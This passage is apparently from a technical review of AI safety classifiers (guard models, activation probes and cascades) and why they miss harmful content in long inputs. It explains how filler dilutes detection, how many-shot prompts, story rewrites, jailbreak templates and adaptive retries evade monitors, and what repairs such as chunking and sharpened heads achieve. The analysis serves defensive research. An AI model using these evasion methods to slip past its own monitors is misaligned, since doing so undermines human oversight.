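Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six of the guard models to find out why dilution lowers recall. A guard model gives its verdict after reading the whole text. Each of its attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) then spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it has read. Adding filler divides this weight among more tokens.

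Suppose that a harmful passage has $n$ tokens, the filler has $m$, and a head gives each harmful token $r$ times as much weight as a filler token. Leaving aside the guard model's own instructions, the passage receives a share of

$$A=\frac{nr}{nr+m}$$

In an invented example, a harmful passage has $n=100$ tokens, and an attention head gives each of them $r=50$ times the weight of a filler token. The passage gets 97% of the head's attention weight when there are 156 filler tokens, but only 13% when there are 32,668, even though $r$ is unchanged.

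As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention that the six guard models gave to the unsafe passage, averaged over all heads and layers, fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The text became 128 times longer, so the passage still received far more attention than expected from its size alone. When copies of the passage filled the text, its share of attention rose with length.

The verdict depends on the margin between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two possible answers:

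$$\text{margin}=\ell(\text{unsafe})-\ell(\text{safe})$$

A positive margin means the model flags the text. With neutral filler, the average margin shrank in all six models, and in several of them the margin often fell below zero. With copies of the passage, the average mostly stayed the same or rose. Much of the 17.9-point loss under repetition therefore probably comes from the seven models outside this analysis, or from unreadable verdicts, which the margin does not capture.

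The evidence linking attention, margin and recall is partly correlational. After removing the linear effect of the logarithm of length, attention had a correlation of 0.65 with the margin and 0.56 with recall across the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths. Much of the remaining variation is between models, so the correlation with the margin may show that models with more attention on the harmful passage have larger margins, but not that losing attention lowers a given model's margin. Margin and recall had a correlation of 0.83, which is unsurprising because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. Chen and colleagues say that these correlations do not establish strict causality.

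Two interventions provide causal evidence. The first hid parts of texts of 8,192 words or more from the models. The models flagged 47.8% of the full texts, 70.2% when only the unsafe passage was visible, and 24.0% when only an equally long piece of filler was visible. Shortening the text therefore helped only if the harmful passage remained. The 24.0% is oddly high for text with nothing harmful in it, so either the masking disturbed the models or some of the flags on the full texts were for the wrong reason.

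The second intervention increased selected heads' attention to the unsafe passage. The 5% of heads that attended most to the passage supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received, depending on the model. To intervene on, Chen and colleagues chose the 5% that most consistently favoured harmful tokens over filler at every length. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads lowered it by up to 0.3. The chosen heads influence the verdict, but boosting them recovered much less recall than removing the filler did.

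Most of these heads probably performed this task before safety training. Their ranking in each guard model was much the same as in the general-purpose model it was made from, with a correlation of at least 0.74 at the greatest length. Safety training concentrated more of the attention on the top heads without shifting the task to new ones.

### Chunked detection and attention sharpening

Chen and colleagues based two fixes on this analysis, and neither requires further training. Chunked detection splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and flags the whole text if the model flags any piece. If no boundary cuts through a harmful passage, the passage is no more diluted than in a text the size of one chunk.

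The other repair sharpens the selected attention heads by dividing their attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax turns them into weights. This replaces the ratio $r$ in the formula above with $r^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau=0.5$, a ratio of 50 becomes 2,500, and the harmful passage's share of attention in the long example rises from 13% to 88%. A head with no preference has a ratio of 1, which sharpening leaves unchanged. The method does not require locating the harmful passage, but it does require access to the model's internals.

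The best settings vary with length, so Chen and colleagues added a routing table. For each guard model, length and type of text (prompt or answer), the table lists the setting with the highest F1 score on 70% of the benchmark's passages. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe, with recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The guard model first reads the whole text. If it flags the text, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting and runs the repair, unless the table lists the repair as unnecessary.

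The averages for the six guard models are below. The first test uses the remaining 30% of the passages.

| Test | Measure (%) | No repair | Chunked detection | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot attacks | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Harmful requests in generated harmless text | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Lengthened answers, Qwen3Guard test | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
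| Lengthened answers, ReasoningShield test | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunked detection raised scores by 21.8 points on average and sharpening by 12.6, but the gains varied widely across models. Chunked detection improved the two Nemotron guards by 40 points each, Qwen3Guard by less than 2, and PolyGuard not at all. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard had the best scores without repair, so they had less to recover.

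Many-shot prompts are harmful throughout, yet average recall without repair fell from 93% at the shortest length to 39% at the longest. Some failures here, too, had little to do with recognising harm. YuFeng-XGuard caught only 10.6% of these prompts because the demonstrations led it to output something other than a verdict in 88% of cases. It caught all of them with chunked detection.

Most of the benefit came from splitting the text into chunks, which an operator can do without access to the guard model's internals. Using the best single chunk setting for each guard model at every length raised the average score over the five tests from 61.8 to 82.2. The full routing system raised it only slightly further, to 83.6.

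Both repairs take extra computation. Chunked detection with routing processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single ordinary run when the text was 256 words long, and 2.9 times as many when it was 32,768 words long. Sharpening needed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many.

### False alarms accumulate

Chunked detection gives a guard model many more opportunities to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $p$, and its errors on different chunks are independent, it wrongly flags a text of $N$ chunks with probability

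$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A text of 32,000 words contains 125 chunks of 256 words. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, a harmless text of this length has a 72% chance of triggering a false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 12,400.

Chen and colleagues measured the percentage of false alarms for chunks of 256 words, averaged over the six guard models. The last column of the table gives the percentage predicted if each chunk independently had a 1% chance of error.

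| Words in the text | Chunks | Measured false positive rate | Independent errors of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 27.8 | 14.9 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39.1 | 47.4 |
| 32,768 | 128 | 45.4 | 72.4 |

The measured rate starts much higher than 1% because the safe passages come from safety benchmarks, some of which deliberately include harmless requests that sound harmful. It then rises more slowly than it would if each chunk had the same independent chance of error. The increase from one chunk to four corresponds to an error rate of 2.6% per additional chunk, but the increase from 64 to 128 corresponds to only 0.17%. One reason is that the six models differ. A model that flags too readily soon flags most long texts, so further chunks raise its rate very little.

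The choice of filler also keeps these false positive rates down. Chen and colleagues discarded any Wikipedia text that any of their filtering models flagged, so the added chunks were unusually unlikely to cause a false positive. Ordinary documents haven't been filtered this way, so their false positive rate could well grow faster with length.

Larger chunks reduce false alarms. For texts of 32,768 words, the false alarm rate was 34.9% with 512-word chunks and 75.5% with 64-word chunks. However, a harmful passage makes up a smaller share of a larger chunk, so the operator has to balance false alarms against this dilution.

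With routing, the false positive rate on the benchmark's own texts rose from 16.9% to 29.4% under chunked detection and to 21.9% under sharpening. Sharpening reduced false positives on both sets of lengthened answers, while chunked detection increased them on one set and slightly reduced them on the other.

The F1 score understates how much the extra false positives would matter in use, because 58% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 long documents, of which 100 are harmful. At the measured rates, chunked detection would wrongly flag about 2,900 harmless documents instead of 1,700. It could add at most 100 correct flags, even if the guard model had previously missed every harmful document. Fitting the routing table to mostly harmless traffic would probably produce different settings.

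The two attack tests cannot measure any of this because they contain only unsafe texts. A guard model that flagged everything would score 100% on both, so the perfect score for chunked detection on many-shot attacks does not show how many harmless prompts of the same length it would block.

A test by the software company ServiceNow shows a similar problem. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) ran the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, which can process only 512 tokens at once. They split longer texts into overlapping segments and used the highest score. On public collections of attacks, mostly single prompts, the model caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless texts. On records of AI agents at work, up to 32,000 tokens long, it caught 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 71% of harmless records. Length may not be the only cause of the extra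 false alarms, because agents' records are also full of instructions and tool calls.

An operator can avoid a surprise of this kind by setting the threshold for whole texts instead of single chunks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk in this way for a monitor that scores an answer repeatedly as the model writes it:

$$\mathcal R(\lambda)=P\big(\text{some score } s_t<\lambda \;\big|\; \text{the whole sequence is safe}\big)$$

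Lower scores $s_t$ indicate more danger, and $\lambda$ is the alarm threshold. The same definition works for chunks. Limiting the risk of false alarms on long texts requires a lower threshold than limiting it on single chunks, so the guard model will miss more harmful chunks.

### Other detectors on long text

Recall at a fixed threshold does not show whether a detector can no longer tell safe from unsafe texts or merely gives all long texts lower scores. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) used the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe text gets a higher risk score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

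The detector kNNGuard stores a language model's activations for 50 harmless and 50 harmful examples. It classifies a new text by finding the stored examples with the most similar activations. Its AUROC, averaged over two language models, was 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Lowering the threshold could not fix this drop, because the detector barely ranked unsafe long texts above safe ones.

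The harmful subject ran through most of the long texts, and a separate detector could recognise it from the first, middle or last 256 tokens alone, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88, so dilution does not fully explain this case. But the stored examples were all short, and the activations of the final token change as a text gets longer. Replacing the stored examples with ones of more than 512 tokens raised the AUROC on long texts to 0.722. Ronchetti then scored the activations at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the AUROC to 0.828. Using only the highest score gave 0.815.

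Splitting a text does not help when the judgement depends on parts that are far apart. Ronchetti also tested kNNGuard on detecting whether an answer agreed with a source document placed before it. For documents of more than 1,000 tokens, scoring at regular intervals lowered the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, since most of the scored positions came before the answer. Chunked detection would have the same difficulty with a harmful request spread over several passages, none of which is harmful alone.

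In related work on prompt injection, *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hid instructions in papers, CVs, code and emails that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. Even simple injected instructions frequently got past defences that do well on existing short benchmarks. The tasks also differ from those in the short benchmarks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

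### Guard models trained on long text

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning guard models on long text would prevent the loss of recall. Some developers still design guard models for short inputs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard as a fast alternative to guard models that reason. LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens per run, so it would need at least 63 runs to cover a text of 32,000 tokens.

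AprielGuard, ServiceNow's guard model with 8 billion parameters, is an exception. Its training data include texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and long conversations. They had inserted harmful content at various points in about half of the texts. The model flagged 96% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the safe ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it flagged 78% of the unsafe texts and none of the safe ones.

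AprielGuard did much better on the long test than any guard model did on Chen and colleagues' longest texts, but the two tests are not comparable. It also did better on the long test than on public safety benchmarks, where it flagged 89% of unsafe texts and 11% of safe ones. This is probably because the inserted content was easier to recognise, rather than because the texts were longer. The content may have been easier to recognise because the same team produced both the training data and the long test.

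The test also has no short versions of the same texts, and no other guard model was tested on it. On the agents' records, which do allow a comparison, AprielGuard caught 77% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 23% and wrongly flagged 5%. But AprielGuard had trained on agents' records as well as on long texts, so its advantage could come from having seen similar records. Huang and colleagues found that long examples improved refusals more than short ones, which gives some reason to expect a similar benefit for guard models, but AprielGuard's developers did not train a copy on short texts to check.

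## Probes trained on short text and used on long text: a deployment study

To compare training on short text with training on long text, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, trained one on long prompts as well, and tested them on prompts of about a million tokens. Google DeepMind drew on the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from fixed test sets, not from live traffic.

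Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same prompt, because the probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

### The Gemini test sets

The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work, and even from ordinary coding questions. The listed training set is small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turn into attacks.

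Kramár and colleagues made long harmless prompts by taking coding requests from real users and adding related code from public repositories until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Both sets contain the same kind of filler, so a probe cannot separate them by recognising the code.

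The published rates are consistent with 812 long harmless prompts and 231 long attacks, although the paper reports 1,718 long attacks in one place and 436 in another. If each harmful request appears in all three positions, the 231 attacks contain only 77 different requests.

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ with the lowest weighted error:

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau}\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

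The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic thus counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds using only short prompts. If a probe's scores rise or fall as prompts get longer, its threshold will be wrong for long ones.

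### Five ways to combine token scores

A probe computes a score for each token and then pools the scores into one for the whole prompt. Let $y_j$ be the activations for token $j$, after a small neural network has transformed them in all but the simplest probes. The token's score is $s_j=v^\top y_j$, where $v$ is a learned vector. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the five pooling rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
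\text{mean:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j\\
\text{exponential average:}\quad & \max_j e_j,\qquad e_j=\alpha s_j+(1-\alpha)e_{j-1}\\
\text{attention:}\quad & \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j},\qquad a_j=\exp(q^\top y_j)\\
\text{maximum (MultiMax):}\quad & \max_j s_j\\
\text{rolling window:}\quad & \max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}a_j}
\end{aligned}$$

The exponential average starts at $e_0=0$ and uses $\alpha=0.5$, so each new token counts for half of the updated average. In attention pooling, a second learned vector $q$ sets each token's weight. The rolling rule applies attention within windows of $w=10$ tokens and keeps the highest result. The formulas show one head (one set of learned vectors), but attention and MultiMax probes add up the results of several.

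An invented example shows how prompt length affects the result under each rule. Twenty consecutive harmful tokens score +5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the pooled score is above zero. In the attention row, a token scoring +5 gets 50 times the weight of any other, while in the rolling row the weights are equal. The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one token scores +5.

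| Pooling rule | Attack in 50 tokens | Attack in 1,000 | Attack in 900,000 | Harmless, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 4.83 | 2.03 | −0.99 | −0.71 |
| Exponential average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling window | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

With mean pooling, the probe misses the attack once the prompt is longer than 120 tokens, because the harmless tokens dilute the signal from the harmful ones. Attention pooling delays this dilution but does not prevent it, much as in the guard models that Chen and colleagues examined. To flag the attack among 900,000 tokens, the probe would have to give each harmful token about 9,000 times the weight of a harmless one.

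The same weakness is visible in the formula that Kramár and colleagues derive for running an attention probe while the model reads. The probe keeps a running average $A_n$ and updates it with each new token:

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+\beta_{n+1}\,(s_{n+1}-A_n),\qquad \beta_{n+1}=\frac{a_{n+1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}a_j}$$

This avoids storing earlier activations. But the denominator of $\beta$ grows with every token, so a harmful passage late in a long prompt hardly changes the average.

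Maximum pooling has the opposite problem. A single stray token can trigger a false alarm, so false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer, as in chunked detection. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would still trigger an alarm 59% of the time. A rolling window requires several high scores close together to trigger an alarm, unless the attention weights within the window let one token dominate.

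A rolling window over activations also keeps more context than a guard model that reads a text in chunks. Gemini computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it, so the activations in a ten-token window can carry information about earlier parts of the prompt.

### Results on long prompts

The table gives error rates in per cent. In the two rows that name a second training method, Kramár and colleagues trained the probe with one pooling rule and tested it with the maximum instead. The last two rows are for language models that they prompted to classify the text.

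| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Exponential average, linear | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long text | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
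| Maximum, trained with attention | 8.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 44.0 |
| Maximum, trained with rolling window | 8.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The mean and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but in their table it undertriggers, flagging none of the long harmless prompts and missing 87.9% of the long attacks. The table is the better guide because a long input dilutes the signal from an attack, which would cause missed attacks rather than false alarms.

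Probes trained and tested with maximum pooling caught almost every long attack but also flagged between 7.8% and 82.1% of long harmless prompts. Chance may explain part of this range, because the results for maximum pooling varied a great deal between training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained every design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

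Switching to the maximum token score at test time worked well for a probe trained with rolling windows but badly for one trained with attention. A likely reason is that attention training does not penalise a high score on a token with very little weight. Such a score has little effect under attention but can become the probe's output when the maximum is used.

The selected probe, which used rolling windows in both training and testing, missed 3.0% of long attacks (7 of 231, compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%) and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Its miss rate was lower than on short prompts, and its false-positive rate was slightly higher. Both differences would be expected if the highest window score tends to rise with length, but the long attacks also contain different requests, so length may not be the only cause.

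A language model is not necessarily better than a probe at detecting long attacks. Flash Lite, the smallest of the Gemini 2.5 models tested, missed more than half of them, while Flash detected long attacks about as well as short ones.

Kramár and colleagues also combine all the rates into one weighted test error, which is 2.6% for the selected probe and 3.5% for the attention probe. These figures fit a weight of 2 for misses instead of the stated 5. The stated weights give 4.2% and 7.3%, which makes the selected probe's advantage larger, but the individual rates are a safer basis for comparison.

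*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tested detectors for false statements in language models' answers, also found that the choice of pooling matters more in longer text. On one model, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points of AUROC when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, so mean pooling made the ranking worse and did not merely shift the scores. These answers are far shorter than the Gemini prompts, though.

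### The cost of training on long text

Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%. Attention pooling can therefore work on long text if the probe learns to give harmless tokens almost no weight.

Training on long text cost 22 times as much as training on short text. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in accelerator memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to build a system that moved data in and out during training. They conclude that a better pooling rule can achieve similar results with short training data alone.

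The evidence supports this for one kind of long input, a complete harmful request surrounded by harmless code, but does not show which approach is more accurate. The rates for the probe trained on long text do not correspond to whole numbers of errors in 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, so its test set was probably slightly different. The gap between 1.3% and 3.0% is also only a handful of prompts.

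A 22-fold increase in the resources needed for training may be acceptable for one small probe, but not for a search over thousands of designs. Kramár and colleagues ran such a search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum pooling, which it had not been given.

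The best AlphaEvolve design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Overall, it was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe. It was trained only on short text and conversations, but the search that produced it received feedback on some long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short text.

### Probes that read only the last token

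Some probes avoid pooling by reading the activations at the prompt's final token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined why such probes miss jailbreaks. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts on three open models. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, both alone and inside jailbreak templates. The table gives the percentages flagged, along with false positives on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The trajectory model in the last two columns is an alternative that Doda proposes.

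| Model | Plain requests | Inside a template | XSTest | Trajectory model, inside a template | Trajectory model, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

A larger probe did not solve the problem. Making its internal layer 16 times as wide raised detection to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

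Doda then applied the same probes at every position in the missed prompts. In 279 of the 696, a program could locate the original request inside the template. In all of these, the probe flagged the request where it appeared, but its score had fallen below the threshold by the last token. The model had represented the harmful content in a form that the probe could recognise, but the probe was reading the wrong position. The other 417 prompts might have failed for a different reason.

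Taking the highest score over all positions did not help, because it flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. Doda had trained the probes only on final tokens, so training had not kept their scores low at other positions. This resembles the poor result for the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with attention and tested with the maximum.

The trajectory model instead compares the whole sequence of activations with typical harmful and harmless sequences. It compresses each token's activations to 64 numbers, $z_t$, and fits a simple statistical model of how they change from token to token, once for each class. The score for a prompt of $T$ tokens is

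$$s(z_{1:T})=\frac1T\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big]$$

This detected 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes had missed, with fewer false positives. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector and leaves tests with controlled length to future work. Such tests could well expose a weakness. Dividing by $T$ makes the score an average over tokens, so a short harmful passage in a very long document would be diluted, as under mean pooling.

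### Conversations

Harm spread over several messages may not produce a high score in any ten-token window. The selected Gemini probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over a conversation, even though its training data included a few such conversations.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this case in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. It is a separate model with its own text encoder, not a probe. The encoder processes each message separately, producing a summary vector and a vector for each token. A second, smaller transformer then compares the summaries and can attend to individual tokens in any message.

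Encoding messages separately saves a lot of computation. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so ordinary attention compares about 37.7 million token pairs per layer. Encoding the messages separately reduces this to about 1.6 million, and the second transformer adds comparatively little.

The detector was trained on 98,626 conversations. On a test set of 14,038 others, it caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. When Hu, Salih and colleagues replaced the second transformer with an average of the summaries, the detector caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%. Averaging thus loses information across messages, including their order, as well as across tokens.

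Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the specialised detector, which was trained on many of the attack strategies in the test set, such as gradual escalation and a single harmful message in a harmless conversation. The study removed overlapping conversations from the test set, but not overlapping strategies.

"Long" in the title refers to the number of messages. The test conversations average 9.3 messages and about 2,000 tokens. The detector keeps only the 24 most recent messages and truncates each to 256 tokens, so it would miss a harmful request at the end of a pasted document.

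### Unfamiliar attacks

The selected Gemini probe handled long prompts well but did much worse on some new kinds of short attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed in two such sets. The last column shows the share of harmless security conversations flagged.

| Classifier | Existing jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.3 |
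| Attention, also trained on long text | 3.3 | 35.5 | 4.9 |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 2.4 | 42.5 | 11.5 |
| Maximum, trained with rolling window | 3.6 | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| Exponential average, linear | 3.0 | 14.2 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

For the automated red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues checked the model's responses to make sure the rewritten requests were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, 14 times its miss rate on long attacks. Its pooling rule solves a problem caused by long inputs, but a story can change the activations themselves. The exponential average missed fewer prompts but flagged three quarters of harmless conversations about security.

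These rates also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 in an earlier version of the analysis, the selected probe flagged only 0.4% of long harmless prompts but missed 10.0% of long attacks and 69.6% of the red-teaming set.

The deployment study does not claim that its methods significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker responds to the defence. In one experiment, a language model had ten rounds to improve an attack using feedback from its failures. This succeeded less often than ten independent first attempts would have. An attacker may therefore need persistence more than skill, and a low miss rate on single attempts does not protect against someone who keeps trying.

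In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) had already found limited transfer between attack types. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed. On new examples of known methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. When they left one method out of training, accuracy on that method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except for a Mistral model without safety training.

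They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. But their probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a request was harmful. The same harmful request can be labelled a success or a failure depending on the attack, so a probe for harmful content may transfer better. The selected Gemini probe missed only 2.4% of existing jailbreaks, although its listed training data includes no separate collection of them.

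Newer work on malicious prompts still finds that probes do clearly worse on datasets absent from their training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can do well by recognising the source of a prompt. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

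The shared filler in the long Gemini tests avoids part of this problem, but in the short training prompts, attacks and ordinary traffic came from separate sources. Some of the misses on rewritten attacks could therefore be due to the style of the training prompts.

A simpler change may help probes transfer to new datasets. Before the probe reads the activations, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the input. The added instruction consistently improved detection on benchmarks absent from training. Even an instruction with a meaningless criterion improved the ranking of prompts, while naming the real criterion helped most at low false positive rates. The tests used single chat messages, so they do not show whether the benefit extends to long documents.

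### Cascades with a larger model

A cascade sends only some prompts from the probe to a more expensive classifier. With $p$ for the probe's score and two thresholds, the rule that Kramár and colleagues use is

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } p\le\tau_1\\ \text{verdict of the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<p<\tau_2\\ \text{attack} & \text{if } p\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

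To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then move the prompts with the lowest and highest scores to the probe, at each step choosing those that add the least error per language model call avoided.

A cascade that sends only the probe's uncertain prompts to a language model can make fewer errors than either classifier alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe misclassifies 260 of 10,000 prompts and the language model misclassifies 200. The probe is uncertain about 800 prompts, which include 150 of its errors, and the language model misclassifies 40 of those 800. The cascade then makes $110+40=150$ errors and calls the language model for only 8% of the prompts.

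Kramár and colleagues found that combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. They report the share of prompts sent to Flash as both 8% and about 3%. Both figures are above 2%, so they fit the reported cost only if those prompts were cheaper than average. They also compared the thresholds on the test data itself, and most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

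A cascade still needs a good pooling rule. In the example with 900,000 tokens, the mean probe scores the attack almost the same as a harmless prompt, so the attack would probably score below $\tau_1$ and never reach the language model. The same applies to a rewritten attack that the probe misclassifies with high confidence as a harmless story.

Anthropic's cascade differs slightly in that the first stage never blocks anything by itself. Cunningham and colleagues pass every exchange it flags to the second stage. In an early version, a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a model that cost three times as much per exchange. Screening still made up 77% of the total cost because the small model ran on every exchange.

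Replacing the screening model with a linear probe, and adding a probe to the second stage, cut compute by a further factor of eight. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the earlier single classifier on everything. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over a sliding window of tokens, so that one stray token cannot make a whole exchange look harmful.

Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. None found a single jailbreak that obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is stronger evidence of robustness to adaptive attackers than the Gemini study offers. However, the test covered the whole cascade and used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it does not show how the probe would perform by itself or on questions about cyberattacks.
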